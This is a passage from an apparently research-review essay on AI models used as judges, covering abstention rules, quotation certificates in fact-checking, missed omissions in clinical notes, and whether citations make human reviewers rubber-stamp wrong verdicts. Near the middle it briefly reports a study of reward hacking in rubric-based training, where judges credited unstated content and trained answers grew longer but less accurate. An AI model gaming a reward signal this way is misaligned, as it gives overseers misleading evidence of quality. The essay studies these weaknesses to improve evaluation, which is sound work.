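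If nobody reviews the abstentions, their value depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. In the main test, keeping the 24 verdicts would leave 14 mistakes, while overruling them leaves 24 abstentions. If we count every abstention as harmful, overruling is worthwhile only if an abstention does less than 58% as much harm as a mistake (14/24). With the full collections, the threshold is 46% (17/37). A newspaper that could be sued over a false accusation would probably accept the abstentions. A developer who uses the verdicts as rewards in training may not, because an abstention gives the model nothing to learn from.

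One kind of mistake can also do more harm than the other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends letting a program's rejection override a language model's approval, but never letting the approval override the rejection. This rule suits a system in which wrongly approving something does much more harm than wrongly rejecting it. The rule also makes the system stricter, whether or not the program's rejections are accurate.

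### Verdicts that contradict their own evidence

The judges made other mistakes like the Labor Day one. Pavlíček and colleagues found 27 overruled verdicts in which the judge answered "supported" or "refuted" even though every passage it had confidently assessed favored the opposite verdict. Eight of the ten judges did this at least once, including the one with 122 billion parameters.

In these 27 cases, the judge had recorded no confident evidence for the verdict it gave. This failure is stranger than the one in *Cherry-pick Override*, where judges chose one side after listing evidence for both.

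The wording of the claim may be partly responsible. In the main test, the 9-billion-parameter judge contradicted itself on five claims for which it had the complete evidence. All five were false, but the judge answered "supported" each time. Two contained a negation, like "incapable" in the Labor Day claim, so the judge may have lost track of what "supported" referred to. The judge also gives its verdict first and may settle on one before assessing the passages. The researchers didn't test the reverse order.

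Instead of discarding these verdicts, a program could change "supported" to "refuted" when every confidently assessed passage refutes the claim. This would have given the right answer in all five cases in the main test and in 19 of the 27 cases across the ten judges. Neither abstaining nor keeping the original verdict could have been right in more than the other eight.

Overruling verdicts worked much better for some judges than for others. The passages pointed to the right answer in all 14 cases for the three Qwen models, but in only 5 of 13 for the other judges. A developer should therefore check on labelled examples whether a judge's assessments of passages are more reliable than its verdicts before letting a program act on those assessments.

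Repair can't help when the judge's verdict is right but its record of the evidence is incomplete. In each of two cases, two passages together proved a claim, and the judge correctly answered "supported" but marked each passage as partial support. The stance rule required a single passage that supported the whole claim, so it overruled the verdict. The same rule would fail on the refund log, where neither line 4 nor line 5 alone shows that the agent gave the amount after paying. A better rule would let the judge cite several passages and assess them together.

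Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend abandoning such rules. They argue that a fact-checker's reader has little use for a verdict that can't be tied to a passage, however often such verdicts are right. A developer who accepts this argument might choose the rules even if doing so loses six correct verdicts in a hundred. But developers should measure the loss, much of which came from a word list that would be easy to improve.

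### When the right answer is often "insufficient"

An abstention rule should do better when many claims really can't be decided. *MiniVer-V* (Chen, Kong and Cai, 2026) tested one on claims about 195 short videos. Annotators had labelled 59 of them "insufficient". The evidence was descriptions of video frames, transcripts of speech and web search results.

The system adds pieces of evidence one at a time, starting with the most relevant. After each addition, the judge assesses whether the evidence is sufficient for a verdict. The search stops when the judge rates it sufficient with a confidence of at least 0.8. If the evidence doesn't pass this test with up to ten pieces, the system outputs "insufficient". A second version runs the same search but asks for a verdict even when the evidence never passes the test.

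With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rule increased the number of correct verdicts from 102 to 106. The system recognised 23 of the 59 undecidable claims, up from 12, but correctly decided 83 of the other claims, down from 90. The improvement on undecidable claims is statistically clear, but the gain in overall performance is not.

| Claims | Labelled as lacking enough evidence | Right without the rules | Right with the rules |
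|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 34 of 100 | 80 | 81 |
| FEVER 2.0 | 31 of 93 | 69 | 69 |
| AVeriTeC | 7 of 100 | 71 | 65 |
| MiniVer-V | 59 of 195 | 102 | 106 |

The rules reduced accuracy only on AVeriTeC, where few claims lacked evidence. This fits the formula above, because $q$ tends to be small when abstaining is rarely the right answer. But the attribution review also acted almost entirely on AVeriTeC, so the rarity of undecidable claims isn't the only possible explanation for the loss.

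A much simpler rule performed about as well overall as the step-by-step search. Chen and colleagues showed the judge all the evidence and changed any verdict with a stated confidence below 0.8 to "insufficient". The average F1 across the three labels was 0.525, compared with 0.510 for the search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the search used about a sixth as much evidence and recognised more of the undecidable claims. It also provides a set of evidence with each abstention, which a reader can inspect.

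The benefit again depended on the judge. With GPT-5.5, the rule also improved recognition of undecidable claims. With Qwen2.5 72B, recognition barely improved, and the average F1 fell from 0.526 to 0.489, though that drop could be due to chance. Qwen often judged the evidence sufficient too early, and it ended up with only one piece of evidence for 60% of the claims. An abstention rule can't correct this error if it relies on the judge to decide when the evidence is sufficient.

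### A program or a model to apply the rules

A developer could also write strict evidence rules into the judge's instructions and let the judge apply them. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang et al., 2026) compared the two approaches in a system that checks claims in research papers. Separate checks examine the literature, derivations, code and experiments, and a language model assesses whether each piece of evidence is sufficient. The system then labels the claim "supported", "flawed", "questioned" or "unverified".

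Normally a program assigns the label. A claim counts as supported if at least two-thirds of the relevant checks found sufficient evidence and no contradiction remains. In the comparison, a language model assigned the labels using the complete rules and the same evidence. The researchers also ran the program with a lenient rule that requires sufficient evidence from only one check.

| Who assigned the label | Checks that must find sufficient evidence | Sound claims labelled "supported" | Faulty or doubtful claims labelled "supported" |
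|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Two-thirds | 80.9% | 12.4% |
| Program | Two-thirds | 77.6% | 6.8% |
| Program | One | 84.7% | 10.4% |

The program nearly halved the rate at which the system accepted bad claims. Annotators had labelled 4,033 claims as sound and 3,050 as faulty or doubtful, so the program prevented about 171 false acceptances but also about 133 correct ones. The language model had the same rules and evidence, so it evidently didn't apply the rules consistently. Even the program's lenient rule did better than the language model in both columns.

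Tightening the program's own rule lost more correct acceptances for each false one avoided. Moving from one check to two-thirds of the checks avoided about 110 false acceptances but lost about 286 correct ones, a ratio of 2.6 to 1. That may be acceptable for peer review, because a human reviewer can examine a claim marked "unverified", whereas a claim marked "supported" may get no further attention.

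The *FactReview* results are more favourable to strict rules than those of Pavlíček and colleagues, partly because the two studies measure success differently. Yue and colleagues count false acceptances separately, while Pavlíček and colleagues use overall accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. The *FactReview* rule also combines several checks, so when three or more apply, a claim can still pass if one finds too little evidence. In Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checking system, a single badly triggered review was enough to remove a correct verdict.

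### Keeping the judge's verdict unless better evidence turns up

A system can keep a judge's verdict, even a poorly supported one, and replace it only when a separate procedure finds documented evidence for another answer. Pavlíček's team tested this in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* on 300 AVeriTeC claims. Each claim came with a fixed set of passages, some relevant and some written for other claims.

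The procedure works as follows:

1. Two language models separately propose findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. A program checks that the quotations occur in the passages.
3. An auditor, also a language model, reads each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support.
4. The program keeps a finding only if the auditor reads it the same way as the model that proposed it.
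5. If the remaining findings settle the claim, the program issues a certificate with a verdict and its quotations. Otherwise the procedure abstains.

With a 9-billion-parameter model in every role, the procedure issued 166 certificates, 78% of which were right. An ordinary judge using the same model decided 203 claims and got 75% right. Demanding a certificate therefore made the system decide less often but hardly more accurately. When the researchers scored each abstention as "not enough information", the procedure got 164 claims right, compared with 186 for the judge. The procedure abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the judge got right.

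Some of those abstentions came from overly rigid rules. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP. Three passages gave the share as 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%, and three judges correctly answered "refuted". In one run, both proposing models quoted the figures, and the auditor agreed that these figures refuted the claim. But the program allowed a numerical comparison only if the claim stated the period it covered, which this one didn't. All six versions of the procedure abstained.

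The procedure worked better when certificates could replace the judge's verdict but the verdict stood whenever the procedure abstained. This combined system got 195 claims right, nine more than the judge alone. The improvement of three percentage points is at the edge of statistical significance (95% interval 0 to 6). A 27-billion-parameter judge got 156 right alone, fewer than the smaller judge, because it abstained more often. Certificates raised its score to between 176 and 186, depending on which models filled the roles, so at best it matched the smaller judge alone.

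Across the six versions, certificates also replaced between 3.8% and 5.1% of the judge's correct verdicts with wrong ones, exceeding the 2% limit the researchers had set in advance.

Part of the gain may come from considering each claim more than once. The researchers asked the smaller judge about each claim five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. This method got 196 claims right and cost slightly less than the certificates. A majority vote doesn't produce the checked quotations that a certificate does, so the choice between them depends on whether anyone will use those quotations.

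A certificate doesn't guarantee that its quotations are relevant. In another test, the researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The smaller judge still decided 43 of the 300 claims. The procedure issued 38 certificates with the same model, a difference that could be due to chance, and 25 with a larger auditor. Most of these verdicts matched the reference labels, so some of the passages may have been relevant by accident, or the models may have learned the answers in training.

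One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. A passage traced an unrelated news story to a prank website called React 365. Both proposing models quoted this as refuting the claim, and the auditor accepted the quotation because it mistook the website for the source of the claim about animals. The quotation was genuine and the models agreed on its meaning, so the program issued a certificate for "refuted".

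## Which judgments cannot be settled by a quotation?

A judge cannot quote what a text leaves out. Suppose the shop in the refund example requires its agents to explain how to appeal whenever a customer gets only part of their money back, and the log never mentions appeals. We now add the criterion "the agent left out nothing the customer needed to know". The correct answer is "not met", but a judge can't quote the missing advice to support it. A judge that wrongly answers "met" also has nothing to quote, because no line shows that the agent said everything the customer needed to know.

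If the criterion were narrowed to "the agent told the customer how to appeal", an evaluator could prove "met" by quoting a single line, but proving "not met" would still require the whole log. Workers in McDonnell and colleagues' study had the same trouble when they had to justify calling a web page irrelevant.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI judges notice such omissions.

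The 495 pairs of notes come from 112 acted, simulated or scripted consultations. One note in each pair contains every fact on a checked list drawn from the transcript. The other is a copy with one planted error, either a missing fact (293 pairs) or an added or altered statement (202 pairs). The judge reads the transcript with one note at a time.

The main measure is how often the judge scores the flawed copy lower than the original, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5. One judge scored the copy with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%, so its result was 0.27 + 0.63/2 = 0.585.

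Fox and colleagues tested eighteen judge configurations:

- Eight simple designs cover every combination of three choices. The judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also that the note is complete. It answers yes or no, or gives a score from 0 to 10. It answers once, or the system combines eight answers.
- Eight comparison judges are closer to what developers use. They include a commercial judge in three wordings, a checklist judge, a hand-written prompt with eight worked examples, and a prompt written by an automatic optimiser.
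- Two pipelines list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one.

The table shows some of the results. The last row is the optimiser's prompt, run again with more room to reason.

| Judge | Score on added or altered statements | Score on omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, one answer | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
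| Support and completeness, yes/no, eight answers | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, 0–10, eight answers | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Checklist judge | 0.744 | 0.647 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Longer pipeline | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimiser's prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The eight simple designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The best of them missed 92% of the notes with an omission. The design that caught the most of these notes missed 58% of them and flagged a third of the clean notes.

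Each of the three choices raised the omission score slightly. On average, asking about completeness raised it by 0.052, using a 0–10 scale by 0.053, and combining eight answers by 0.036. But the judges that flagged more of the incomplete notes also flagged more of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues attribute the problem to how language models process text. A model relates the words in a text to one another, and a missing passage provides no words to relate. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), which they cite, models compared an original document with an edited copy. The models found most insertions, but their scores fell by an average of 57% on deletions. Marking the gaps with placeholders recovered much of the loss, but a judge would have to identify what is missing before it could insert them.

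### Listing the facts first

Both of the more successful methods in the table turn the question "is anything missing?" into a series of questions about whether something is present. The longer pipeline works as follows:

1. A model lists the facts that the transcript establishes, without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance.
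3. The judge decides whether the note contains each fact.
4. A program flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

The pipeline can now support a claim of omission by quoting the words in the transcript that the note should have recorded. A reviewer who is told that a note lacks the patient's clindamycin allergy can check the claim in seconds.

The optimiser independently produced a similar method, a prompt that has the judge list the transcript's facts and check them one by one in a single response. This caught more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost per note ($0.046 against $0.45), but it output only a score, without identifying the missing facts.

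Giving the judge the list of facts accounts for only about a third of the improvement. On a held-out set of 151 pairs, a plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions, a judge that received the list but still gave one overall score scored 0.634, and a pipeline that gave a separate verdict on each fact scored 0.786. One missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an overall impression. Averaging the separate verdicts loses most of their value for the same reason. At the same false-alarm rate, flagging a note when any critical fact was judged missing caught 20.6% of the incomplete notes, while a threshold on the average caught 7.6%.

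Most of the judges had to answer without reasoning first, which could have put them at a disadvantage, so Fox and colleagues reran some of them on the held-out pairs with a large reasoning budget. The table shows their scores on omissions.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Support and completeness, one overall score | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same, with the list of facts | 0.634 | 0.699 |
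| Hand-written prompt with examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Optimiser's prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |
| Separate verdict on each fact | 0.786 | not tested |

Reasoning closed about half the gap between the plain judge and the pipeline. It also improved the judges' scores on added and altered statements, so they remained much worse at spotting omissions than at spotting those errors.

Listing facts can miss invented sentences, because they don't reduce the number of facts that a note covers. The longer pipeline therefore scored only 0.661 on added or altered statements, and a system that uses such a list needs a separate check for unsupported statements. Neither method could reliably detect a removed statement when the note still stated the same fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these 57 notes, and the optimiser's prompt flagged four. Not flagging them may sometimes be reasonable, since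 the note still contains the fact.

The advantage was smaller on 261 real notes from commercial scribes. At its original threshold, the optimiser's prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also 44% of those without a confirmed error. With a stricter threshold, it caught 32.2% at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, while the best simple design caught 29.9% at a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. When the pipeline flagged a note with a confirmed omission, it usually named the fact that reviewers had found missing (34 of 45 notes).

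Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, and the physician who checked most of the clinical material is a co-author. Their main results come from one family of GPT models. A Gemini judge showed the same weakness on omissions, but it caught about a fifth of them in a single call, with few false alarms. None of the comparisons tested judges with and without a quotation requirement, so the study measures how well judges detect omissions but not whether citing evidence affects their detection.

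### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can be right that something is missing but wrong about what is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether chatbots' answers to medical questions left out anything important. The judges' verdicts were only slightly better than chance. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the omission in 24.6% of cases, partly agreed in 45.2% and had entirely different concerns in 30.2%.

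In one case, a pregnant woman asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer didn't tell her to avoid weights that could fall on her abdomen. The judge's objection was that it didn't say when to stop exercising or which conditions make lifting unsafe. The verdicts matched, but revising the answer to address only the judge's objection would have left out the clinician's warning.

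GPT-5 mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. The other two judges were older open models, so stronger judges may agree with clinicians more often.

Ordinary accuracy counts an objection to a faulty text as correct even when the judge objects for the wrong reason. A judge that objects to every text is right about every faulty one, even if it never notices the actual fault. To avoid this in their study of outdated internet standards, Shah and colleagues made the judge choose a reason for each objection from a fixed list. They counted an outdated citation as caught only if the judge said that a newer document had replaced the one cited.

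Requiring the right reason lowered the success rate most in a pilot where Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the citation but not the documents. It objected to all 24 outdated citations, a success rate of 100% if any objection counted, but gave the right reason for only 11 (46%).

When the judges could read descriptions of both documents, the reason mattered mainly for correct citations. The table shows how many answers out of 48 each judge objected to.

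| Judge | Outdated citations: any objection | Outdated citations: right reason | Correct citations: any objection | Correct citations: called outdated or not yet published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 |

Ignoring the judges' reasons would have made three of them appear to have wrongly rejected about two in five correct citations. Almost none of those objections were about whether the document was current. The question may have prompted them by naming the older document's title.

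An evaluator can give the right reason for a judgment by coincidence. In the pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly identified 42 of 48 outdated citations as replaced, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that cited the same documents on dates before their replacements existed. It apparently rejected old documents without comparing the dates.

The study also shows that a judge can draw the wrong conclusion from missing information. As described earlier, judges missed many outdated citations when an incomplete record wrongly listed the old document as in force. Shah and colleagues also tried the wording "no replacement recorded", which was true. Gemini still caught only 6 of the 24 affected citations, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude 11 and Gemma none. Each judge caught more when it was given no record at all. A judge could quote the new wording accurately, but it doesn't show that no replacement exists.

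The judges did not comment on most of the missed citations. When the researchers added "the record conflicts with the evidence" to the list of reasons, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 citations, so it had often detected the conflict. The other three judges chose it for at most three.

### Qualities of a whole text

Some criteria concern a text as a whole. If the criterion is "the agent was polite throughout", one rude line can disprove it, but proving it requires reading everything the agent said. Coherence is even harder to settle with a quotation, because it depends on how the parts fit together, and each part may look fine alone. Such criteria are common. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) lists clarity, conciseness and readability among the qualities that researchers ask AI judges to rate.

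AI judges tend to agree with people less on qualities that a quotation cannot settle. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), AI judges and human annotators agreed 78% to 84% of the time on which research plan better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was clearer to carry out. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives examples of judges putting little or no weight on whether medical advice was affordable or reassuring. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common the problem is.

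Low agreement doesn't prove that the judges are wrong, because people disagree about clarity and tone too. It also doesn't show whether quotations would help. A judge could quote a typical passage and still give the text a score that few readers would agree with.

### Conclusions that no single passage states

Suppose the criterion is "the refund covered at least two-thirds of what the customer asked for". The log shows a request for $80 on line 1 and a refund of $50 on line 4. The refund covered 62.5% of the request, so the right verdict is "not met", but no line contains that percentage. The judge has to cite both lines and do the division correctly. A text search can check the quotations but not the arithmetic. A rule that requires one passage to prove the whole verdict will fail here, as it did in Pavlíček and colleagues' system.

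When judges make mistakes on such tasks, they may accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers to maths and general reasoning problems. For the three best judges, about 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers they had accepted.

A judge can also confirm each stated reason without noticing that the explanation is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested this with explanations of why requests were denied. If a shop refuses a refund because the request is late and the box is open, an explanation that mentions only the deadline is true but incomplete, since a customer who meets the deadline next time will still be refused if the box is open.

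Three judges rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on whether the reasons were true, and on whether changing exactly those facts would get the request approved. The table shows how well each rating separated explanations that would work from those that wouldn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would changing these facts work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 |
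| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for truth, so the truth ratings were little help in predicting whether an explanation would work. But two of the judges could recognise a useless explanation when asked about the outcome. For criteria that combine several facts, asking about the conclusion may help more than demanding a quotation for each fact.

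### Knowledge from outside the text

Quoting the log can't settle whether the refund complied with consumer law, because a judge could quote every line accurately and still misremember the law. The obvious remedy is to give the judge the relevant law as well, which fits the earlier finding that judges improve most when they receive evidence they lacked.

Fox and colleagues measured how well a judge finds errors without a transcript to compare the text with. They gave their best simple design 156 clinical texts that each contained one medical error, such as a wrong treatment, and 144 correct texts. The judge had to rely on the text and its own medical knowledge. It caught 51% of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. Quoting the suspect sentence would show the reader where the alleged error is, but would not show that it is an error.

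### Do judges favour what is easy to quote?

Requiring a judge to cite evidence could bias it towards explicit statements. If a student makes a point through an example instead of stating it outright, the judge may have no sentence to quote and may give no credit. There seems to be no direct test of this. Such a test would need pairs of texts that make the same point explicitly and implicitly, and would compare how they are judged with and without the requirement.

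*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) includes a German prompt for grading students' answers that tells the judge to count only clearly recognisable content, add nothing implicit and choose the lower level when in doubt. This could penalise students who write indirectly, but it could also correct a judge that is too generous. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that three stronger models all rejected. In 34.6% of them, the judge had treated something unstated as if it were in the text.

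Two studies provide indirect evidence about the criteria themselves. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 90.2% of the criteria in a widely used training set require something to be present and only 8.6% require something to be absent. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training on such rubrics made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

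Ryu and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct. With this change, a judge preferred the trained model to the original in 68.0% of comparisons on one set of medical questions, up from 10.6%. The rubric's criteria caused the problem, not a demand for quotations, but requiring a quotation for every criterion might encourage developers to write even more criteria that a quotation can satisfy.

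### Different evidence for different criteria

One remedy is to ask for evidence that fits the criterion:

| Type of criterion | Example | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Something is present | The agent stated the refund limit | The line that states it |
| Nothing important is missing | The agent gave all the required information | A list of required facts, with a verdict and any matching line for each |
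| Several facts combined | The refund covered two-thirds of the request | Every line used, and the calculation |
| A quality of the whole text | The agent was polite throughout | Typical lines and the worst exception |
| Outside knowledge | The refund complied with the law | Lines from the log and the relevant legal text |

The list of required facts has the best support. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) also used one to find omissions in clinical notes. Their judge checked each fact from the transcript separately and found 79% of the omissions that clinicians had marked, though only 56% of its reports matched the clinicians' labels. When the clinicians reviewed the disagreements, they accepted some of the other reports as correct.

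Gupta and colleagues, who work for a company that makes an AI scribe, also tested how well an AI judge detects information in the wrong section of a note, a common complaint. They compared one broad question with three narrow ones, such as whether the physical examination section contains test results. In both versions, they told the judge to extract quotations before deciding. They scored each version by the share of planted errors the judge found minus the share of clean notes it wrongly flagged.

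| Judge | One broad question | Average of narrow questions | Narrow questions combined into one alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

The narrow questions were more reliable than the broad one on average, but only because of the two about the physical examination section. The third, about patient history in the assessment and plan, was no more reliable than the broad one with any of the models. False alarms also added up when a positive answer to any one narrow question was enough to flag a note. Narrow questions are therefore better for locating some specific faults, while the broad question is better for deciding whether a note needs any review.

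When there is nothing to quote, a judge could also state where it looked, for example "I searched lines 1 to 6 for any mention of an appeal and found none". A reviewer could then check those lines. A program could confirm that the statement covers every line, but not that the judge considered every line. Nobody seems to have measured whether such statements make verdicts more accurate.

There is also little evidence on rules for whole-text qualities. The essay-scoring system RULERS has a rule for tone, but its developers tested the evidence rules only as a group, so we don't know whether the tone rule helped.

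## Do citations make a wrong verdict harder to notice?

Even when a citation doesn't change a judge's verdict, it can affect whether readers notice that the verdict is wrong. They may catch more mistakes if they look up the cited lines, but fewer if they take the citation as a sign that the verdict is sound.

Suppose a judge answers "met" or "not met" and is right in a share $a$ of cases. A reviewer corrects a share $d$ of the wrong verdicts but also overturns a share $f$ of the right ones. After the review,

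$$\text{accuracy} = a(1-f) + (1-a)d$$

The table shows what citations might do to a reviewer of a judge that is right 90% of the time. The percentages are invented.

| Effect of adding citations | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts overturned | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2% | 93.2% |
| Checking becomes easier | 80% | 1% | 97.1% |
| The reviewer becomes complacent | 20% | 1% | 91.1% |

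The complacent reviewer agrees with 97.1% of the judge's verdicts, and the careful one agrees with 91.1%. High agreement between reviewer and judge is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations make people trust a chatbot more. They recruited 303 paid participants online through Prolific. Each participant asked GPT-4 ten questions of their own, received answers of up to three sentences, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no citations, one citation or five. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 110 got relevant ones and 87 got random ones taken from other participants' questions.

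The citations could not have made the answers more accurate, because the researchers added them afterwards. Their software searched Google for each finished answer and attached the top results, so even the relevant citations were pages on the same subject, not sources the model had used.

Participants still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, and answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests, because the test treated about 3,040 ratings as independent even though each person gave ten.

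Participants rarely looked at the citations. Each citation appeared as a number, and moving the mouse over it showed its web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 114 of the 197 participants never did it. These figures may overstate how often participants checked the sources, since a web address doesn't show what the page says.

A random citation looked the same as a relevant one until a participant hovered over it. The lower trust in random citations must therefore come from the minority who hovered, or from other differences between the groups. Seeing one odd address may have been enough to make a participant doubt later answers too.

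The paper's abstract states that even random citations increased trust, but the direct comparison in its main text doesn't support this. That comparison includes answers with random citations only if someone had looked at the citations. These answers had an average trust rating of 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who saw that a citation was irrelevant didn't trust the answer more than one without a citation, but they didn't clearly trust it less either.

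Participants also gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

The experiment shows that citations can raise trust even when the answers are no better. Whether citations also hide mistakes remains unclear, because nobody recorded which answers were wrong or whether participants noticed. People asking a chatbot casual questions also have less reason to check its answers than someone whose job is to review an AI judge.

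### When a quotation makes checking cheap

The case for citations is that they can save a reviewer most of the work of finding an error. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an AI system's explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI system says only that a path to the exit exists, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also draws the path, the person can check whether the path crosses a wall.

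Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system, to find out when people and AI together did better than either did alone. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the advice in five cases, and in all five, people and AI did better together. Two of the five involved factual questions, one on trivia and one on Wikipedia, which makes them the most similar to a reviewer reading the quotation an AI judge cites.

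In the other 24 cases, people couldn't use the explanation to verify the AI's recommendation. Only three showed an improvement, and in those three, people did as well when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence without the explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results had been published. The tasks also differed in many other ways. For example, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend is hard with any explanation, because the case file doesn't contain the outcome.

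Highlighted text can be enough to settle some questions but can mislead on others. If the question is where Albert Einstein was born, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names the city of Ulm is enough. In another example, an AI system calls a film review positive and highlights its opening praise for the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who checks only the highlighted words would accept the wrong verdict with more confidence than if the system had cited nothing.

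Even in the maze, a valid path proves that the exit is reachable, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that it is unreachable. Similarly, a good quotation can confirm that the agent in the refund log stated the limit, but if the quotation is bad, the reviewer has to read the rest of the log to find out whether the agent did.

Fok and Weld also consider the task of finding the nearest of three exits in a maze. They expect that showing the path to the recommended exit would help little, but showing the shortest path to each exit would help a lot. Similarly, a reviewer of the refund log needs both line 4 and line 5 to confirm that the amount came too late.

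A citation can help a reviewer confirm the verdict even if the judge never relied on it. But if the citation for a correct verdict is poor, the reviewer may overturn the verdict, or may have to judge the whole case from scratch and save no time.

### Reviewers who see the verdict first

Reviewers usually see the judge's verdict before they form their own view. Dietz argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that this leads people to approve whatever the judge decided, which she and her colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. In a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues, cited in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, people who saw the system's assessment first usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong. Time pressure and heavy workloads make the problem worse.

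Mistakes that reviewers approve can lead to more mistakes if developers use the reviews to improve the judge, because the approved mistakes then serve as examples of correct verdicts. Sending reviewers only the cases where the judge reports low confidence doesn't solve this, because nobody then checks its confident mistakes.

Agreement with an AI judge is hard to interpret when the reviewer can see the judge's verdict and reason. In *From Small to Large* (2026), researchers hired a veterinarian to check 50 of an AI judge's verdicts on answers to medical exam questions. The veterinarian could see each question, its correct answer, the model's answer, and the judge's verdict and reason. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections and 24 of the 25 acceptances, and found the judge's reason sound in 48 cases.

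The judge may well be that accurate, since it only had to compare answers with a key. But the expert saw every verdict before assessing it, so they may have accepted some without checking them carefully. Even if the expert assessed every verdict independently, one disagreement in 50 is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 11%. If the researchers had secretly reversed ten of the verdicts, they could have measured how many reversals the expert noticed.

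Reviewers may still approve a verdict without properly checking it when a quotation appears next to it, because they read the quotation already knowing what it is supposed to prove. There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers catch more of an AI judge's mistakes when they see the cited lines.

If people grade everything before they see the judge's verdicts, those verdicts can't influence their grades, but they also get no help with a demanding task. Dietz notes that people find it hard to give a long answer a single score and that they change their standards as they work.

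Her alternative is a tool in which people decide what matters and the AI system looks for it:

1. An expert reads sample answers in random order, with the names of the systems hidden. The expert highlights important passages or writes notes, before seeing any AI suggestion.
2. The expert labels each point as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid.
3. A language model rewrites the note as a clear question. It may not add points of its own.
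4. The model shows quotations from the answers that match the point, each with a grade from 1 to 5. The expert can click on a quotation to see its context, and can reword the point if the matches look wrong.

The worked example is about the avocado trade. The expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and notes that crime has risen with demand. The software then finds an answer that mentions the killing of politicians, and the expert decides whether this should count.

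Unlike in a normal review, the quotations here show the expert how the model has applied a standard that the expert has already set, so they are less likely to influence that standard. But the tool is a prototype, and Dietz doesn't report an experiment on whether its users make fewer mistakes.

### Quotations chosen by one advocate or two

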